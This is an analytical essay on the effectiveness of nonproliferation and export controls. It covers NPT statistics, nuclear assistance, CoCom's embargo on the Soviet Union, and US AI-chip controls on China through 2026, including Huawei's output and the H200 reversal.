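In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there would be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel and India. Today there are nine: the five that the NPT recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections.

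The treaty probably achieved less than the gap between forecast and outcome suggests. Kennedy was arguing for arms control, and his numbers described what might happen if it failed. Forecasts of that period also tended to count every country that could build a bomb, and many of those countries had reasons besides the treaty not to build one. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection.

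### Did joining the treaty change anything?

Six of thirteen statistical studies found less proliferation among members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the other seven found mixed results or no significant link, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because governments choose whether to join, and those that don't want a bomb give up nothing by signing.

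Suppose that out of 100 countries, 90 have no interest in nuclear weapons and 10 want them. Of these, 88 of the uninterested countries and 2 of the interested ones join the treaty. If the treaty has no effect, 2 of its 90 members (about 2%) will still pursue a bomb, compared with 8 of the 10 outsiders (80%). A researcher who saw only those percentages could easily credit the treaty with preventing dozens of weapons programmes.

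The treaty does constrain some members. A government that wants a bomb may join under pressure from allies and then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. A new leader who wants weapons may inherit the treaty and hesitate to expel inspectors because that would reveal the plan. In the data, these countries look the same as ones that never wanted a bomb, and all of them have reason to claim they never did.

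Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with otherwise very similar non-members. They put the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a reduction of about five sixths.

CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but not proof. Researchers can only match countries on what they can measure, and governments hide how much they want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would need to be quite large to reverse their finding. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so changing a few dates can change a study's result.

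The estimate is also of little help in judging supply controls, because it measures the effect of joining the treaty, which brings inspections, a public promise and the threat of sanctions all at once. Robert Einhorn, in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, likewise discusses export controls as one part of that package. Suppliers also denied technology mainly to countries outside the treaty, so comparing members with outsiders can't isolate the effect of denial.

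### What was foreign help worth?

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) recorded which states received "sensitive" nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000, meaning help designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Ordinary reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges didn't count.

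He found twelve recipients. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other eight still have none. Six of the nine states that acquired the bomb by 2000 did so without such help.

After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig estimated that sensitive help increased a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. That comparison included many states that never tried. Among the 18 that had a weapons programme, the increase was 338%, or about 4.4 times. This second figure is more relevant to a non-transfer rule, but it is very uncertain. Kroenig's model gives a coefficient of 1.478 with a standard error of 0.694, so the usual 95% range is

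e^(1.478 ± 1.96 × 0.694) ≈ 1.1 to 17 times.

The selection problem also arises here, because governments that badly want a bomb look harder for help. Kroenig compared recipients with similar states that got no help and found an even larger effect, but he couldn't account for how badly each government wanted the weapon. His case studies cite Egypt as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, but his own list shows France helping it with reprocessing in 1980.

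Still, the finding is plausible, and it is compatible with Kemp's evidence that many countries could develop centrifuges alone, because foreign help can shorten a programme that would have succeeded eventually. Kroenig also found that a substantial industrial base multiplied the risk by about thirty, a much larger effect than that of foreign help. Withholding a reprocessing plant leaves a country's industrial base, such as its steel mills and power stations, in place.

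Kroenig's list also suggests why Article I of the NPT didn't prevent more of these transfers. Ten of the twelve recipients got their first sensitive help from a supplier that wasn't in the treaty at the time. The exceptions were Iraq, helped by Italy, and Brazil, helped by West Germany. The Soviet Union helped China before the treaty existed, France and China joined only in 1992, and Pakistan has never joined. The treaty may have restrained its members, or the governments most willing to sell may have stayed out.

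In the 1970s, American pressure ended French plans to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea, which depended on American troops and foreign reactors, ratified the NPT in 1975 and later gave up its secret weapons programme. Pakistan turned to the centrifuge designs that Khan had brought from the Netherlands, and later to China. Denying the plants stopped only South Korea, which had more to lose and no other supplier.

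### The Soviet Union's missing years

CoCom, the Western export-control group, had no treaty, and its members agreed on lists of controlled exports at meetings in Paris. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that CoCom plausibly helped preserve the West's technological lead, but they can't say by how much.

The best-known estimate comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control work. In 1978 he estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, and his estimate doesn't show how much of the lead was due to controls. The Pentagon later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The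 two estimates are hard to reconcile, since the second puts the 1970s lead at no less than twice the first. The second estimate also served officials who wanted tighter controls.

The Soviet Union worked hard to get around the embargo. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were collecting technology, about sixty of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had.

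Some companies sold willingly. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment, so the French breach led to a worse one. France defended its companies' sales by saying the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway.

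The military damage is hard to measure even in this case. The Soviet navy had started making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived, partly because an American spy, John Walker, had revealed how easily the US Navy could track them. The machines probably helped, but part of the improvement would have come without them.

### Longer lists and angrier allies

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists were short. The lists then grew for several reasons. Many civilian goods had military uses, and controlling know-how, as the Bucy Report recommended, made civilian and military uses even harder to separate. American presidents also used export bans to punish Soviet behaviour, including the trial of a dissident and the invasion of Afghanistan. Members of Congress publicized embarrassing sales, such as equipment for a factory whose trucks later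 carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan. Officials faced less criticism for refusing a harmless sale than for approving a harmful one.

Members also asked for exceptions, which reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. One exception let an American company sell machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Once the United States had requested exceptions for its own companies, it struggled to refuse them to other members.

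The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment that used American technology to a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told the companies to honour their contracts, and the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union. Yet conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now, because the members faced a common military threat and did at most 10% of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. China is now the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany.

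American controls on China have also expanded. The United States extended some of its licence requirements to 43 more countries in October 2023, and added memory and 24 kinds of chipmaking equipment in December 2024. A longer list isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of these additions closed gaps that buyers were using, and leaving those gaps open would also have weakened the controls.

### Was the Soviet economy the real obstacle?

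Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed but failed to use it well. Planners set production quotas, so a factory manager who stopped work to install a new process risked missing the target. Companies had few direct links with suppliers or customers to help spread innovations. Copying Western chips also kept Soviet engineers behind, because a chip was outdated by the time they could reproduce it.

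Some of what looks like Soviet inefficiency may have been an effect of the embargo, since smuggled machines arrived without the maker's engineers, spare parts or training. But evidence from the chemical industry suggests that the embargo was not the full explanation. British exporters sold the Soviets chemical equipment openly, with instructions, and in one case plant managers asked them to rewrite "open valve A" to specify both hands and the number of turns. After years of such imports, the Soviet chemical industry still depended on foreign suppliers. The Soviets would probably have struggled with chipmaking machinery too, which was more advanced, even if they could have bought it openly.

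This makes CoCom a poor guide to what denial alone can do, especially in China's case. Chinese companies learned foreign methods of making solar panels, batteries and telecommunications equipment and went on to lead several of those markets.

### Four years of chip controls

Since October 2022, Chinese production of AI chips has grown quickly from a low base. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2025, with about half from its new Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected AI chip sales of $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

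| | China | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI chip | Huawei's, about a quarter as fast as Nvidia's | Nvidia |
| Manufacturing process | 7-nanometre class, without EUV | 3 nanometres and below, with EUV |
| Total AI computing power, 2025 | 14% of the American total | United States |
| AI models | Months behind, by the available estimates | American companies' closed models |

The speed and computing-power figures come from the newspaper's report, which attributes the latter to the research firm Bernstein. The process label is less exact, because foundries choose these names themselves and the names no longer correspond to any single measurement on the chip. Tom's Hardware puts SMIC's newest process in the 7-nanometre class, while Lind and Mastanduno credit SMIC with 5-nanometre chips as well. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

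Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. In September 2026 it said its networking technology would soon link as many as 100,000 in one cluster, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. This uses more electricity and equipment, but China can supply both. The number of working chips therefore limits China more than the speed of each chip. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, although leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia's chips for training.

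Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI first offered a model of the same type. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about three months, which gives a rough idea of China's position because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The gap may be wider in practice, because a company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer experiments even if its best model scores nearly as well.

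### Stockpiles, loopholes and changes of policy

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of how a tight chip control would work, although it is often cited as proof that controls failed. The company said it had trained R1's underlying model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia sold legally in China until late 2023. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips for 2023 and 2024, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Companies could still be training models in 2026 on chips bought then.

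The machine controls also took effect in stages. The Dutch licence requirement for ASML's better immersion machines began almost a year after Washington announced its own rules, and SMIC used that time to buy more of them. Chinese companies had several other sources of computing power, listed below. Smugglers alone may have brought in around 140,000 AI chips in 2024.

| Period | American policy on Nvidia's chips for China | Other ways to get computing power |
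|---|---|---|
| October 2022 – October 2023 | A100 and H100 blocked; A800 and H800 allowed | Stockpiling; immersion machines from ASML |
| Late 2023 – April 2025 | H20 allowed | Separate memory until December 2024; TSMC dies through Sophgo; smuggling |
| April – summer 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Smuggling; rental abroad |
| Late summer – December 2025 | H20 sales permitted again | Huawei's growing output |
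| January – November 2026 | H200 licences case by case | Huawei's growing output; rental abroad |

China has therefore never faced the full set of controls for long. A study comparing Chinese AI before and after October 2022 would measure the combined effect of the rules, their gaps and several reversals, so its result would be a poor estimate of what a well-enforced treaty could do.

### The H200 reversal

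President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Officials had apparently decided that selling older chips while withholding the newest could slow China's drive for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The chips had to go through the United States for testing and incurred a 25% tariff there. The formal rule followed in January 2026.

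According to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, ten Chinese companies had permission by May to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. But Nvidia hadn't delivered any, because the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wanted to support domestic chipmakers, and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. United Daily News reported that a deputy prime minister, Ding Xuexiang, had told large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. He and other senior officials had taken offence when the American commerce secretary said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent.

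Nvidia did eventually begin sales in China, and reported $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips there for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

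The chips in Hong Kong could do more work than Huawei's whole planned output of its newest series. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, while Huawei rates its Ascend 950PR at about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second:

600,000 H200s × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations per second

750,000 Ascend 950PRs × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second

By late 2026, Beijing was responsible for part of China's shortage of computing power. American controls still kept out Nvidia's two newer generations of chips, but China could have had many more H200s if its government had wanted them.

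### The case that the controls bought time

Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released a model adapted to it in April 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind and that the hardware and software were fine. He said the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 was a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity, which he expected to ease in about five years.

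The controls were meant to restrict advanced chipmaking capacity. Huawei can't legally use TSMC, SMIC can't buy EUV machines, and Chinese memory makers haven't yet matched the foreign products that Huawei can no longer import. The Soviet Union had trouble using what it acquired, but Chinese companies have the customers, engineers and money they need and lack a few items that foreign governments won't let them have. These shortages are better evidence of the controls' effect than a comparison of Chinese and American progress, because they can be traced to particular controls.

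The computing gap can be converted into a delay. If computing power doubles every year, a country with 14% of its rival's total is

log₂(1 ÷ 0.14) ≈ 2.8 years

behind. If it triples every year, the delay is 1.8 years. Huawei plans to roughly double the power of its chips with each generation, one a year until 2029, so its fourfold disadvantage against Nvidia's best chip is also worth about two years. Analysts quoted by United Daily News think that matching existing EUV machines will take China at least ten years, though the builders of the Shenzhen prototype hope for chips much sooner.

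Not all of this delay is due to the controls, since American companies also spend more on data centres and China was already behind before 2022. But even if the controls account for only part of a two- or three-year gap, they would be of some value to a government that expects AI to advance quickly. Two extra years for negotiation or safety testing could matter more than which country leads in 2040.

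### The case that they sped up Chinese self-supply

Before the controls, Chinese cloud companies had little reason to buy Huawei's AI chips. Nvidia's were faster, and programmers had spent years writing software for them. A Chinese chipmaker could build a decent processor and still fail because customers didn't want to rewrite their programs for it. Nvidia earned at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue in China, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

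When the United States blocked Nvidia's sales to China, Nvidia's Chinese competitors gained the customers they had lacked. Those customers paid for the next generation of chips, reported faults and adapted their software. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released its new model in April 2026, so the model ran on Ascend chips from the first day. Nvidia and AMD did not get early access to the model. Chinese chipmakers build on this kind of experience, and they would keep it even if the United States allowed Nvidia's sales again.

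Beijing has also set up a new phase of its chip investment fund, worth about $50 billion, and pressed companies to license their manufacturing methods to each other. Chinese chipmakers plan to increase advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the controls may speed up China's technological advance in the long run. They also point out that shortages pushed developers to write more efficient programs, which would remain useful if the shortages ended.

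But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It created the investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Huawei introduced its first Ascend training chip in 2019. American action against the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 had already frightened Chinese buyers, so comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't isolate the effect of the controls introduced then. The 500,000 wafers are also still only planned, and China lacks a reliable domestic source of advanced machines.

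The argument is also stronger against bans on chips than against bans on chipmaking machines. A ban on Nvidia's chips creates customers for Huawei, while a ban on the machines limits how many chips Huawei can sell them. A government worried about China making its own chips could therefore sell it older chips and withhold the machines, which is roughly what Washington tried with the H200. Selling chips in 2023, before Huawei had many orders, might have worked better. By 2026 Beijing preferred to protect its own industry even though its AI companies were short of chips.

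### What data would decide between them?

The two cases can both be right at different dates. Suppose controls halve China's computing power until 2030 but make it independent of foreign suppliers in 2035 instead of 2040. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI by 2030 would favour the controls, while someone who expects it in 2037 would not. Data on chips could show whether such a trade-off exists, but they can't settle the disagreement about when the most dangerous AI will arrive.

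The most useful figures would be SMIC's yields and monthly output, broken down by the origin and age of the machines. If growth comes mostly from Dutch, Japanese and American machines bought before the rules tightened, it should slow as those machines wear out and SMIC runs out of others to convert. Growth from Chinese-made machines would be harder to stop. Outsiders depend on unnamed sources, company announcements and analysts' estimates, several of which repeat one another.

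Records of which chips Chinese developers use to train their best models would help too. A model trained entirely on Ascend chips, at a cost and speed close to Nvidia's, would be strong evidence that Chinese chips can replace American ones. Running a finished model on Ascend chips would be weaker evidence, because it is much easier than training one.

Researchers could test whether controls caused the growth in self-supply by comparing machines that foreign companies may no longer sell to China with machines they may still sell freely. Chinese toolmakers were gaining customers for both before 2022. If their share has since risen equally fast in both groups, Beijing's industrial policy is the more likely cause. If it rose much faster for the banned machines, the controls probably contributed. The comparison would need to cover several years, because a factory may take a year or more to test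 a new machine before ordering it in quantity, and Chinese factories bought many foreign machines before the controls took effect.
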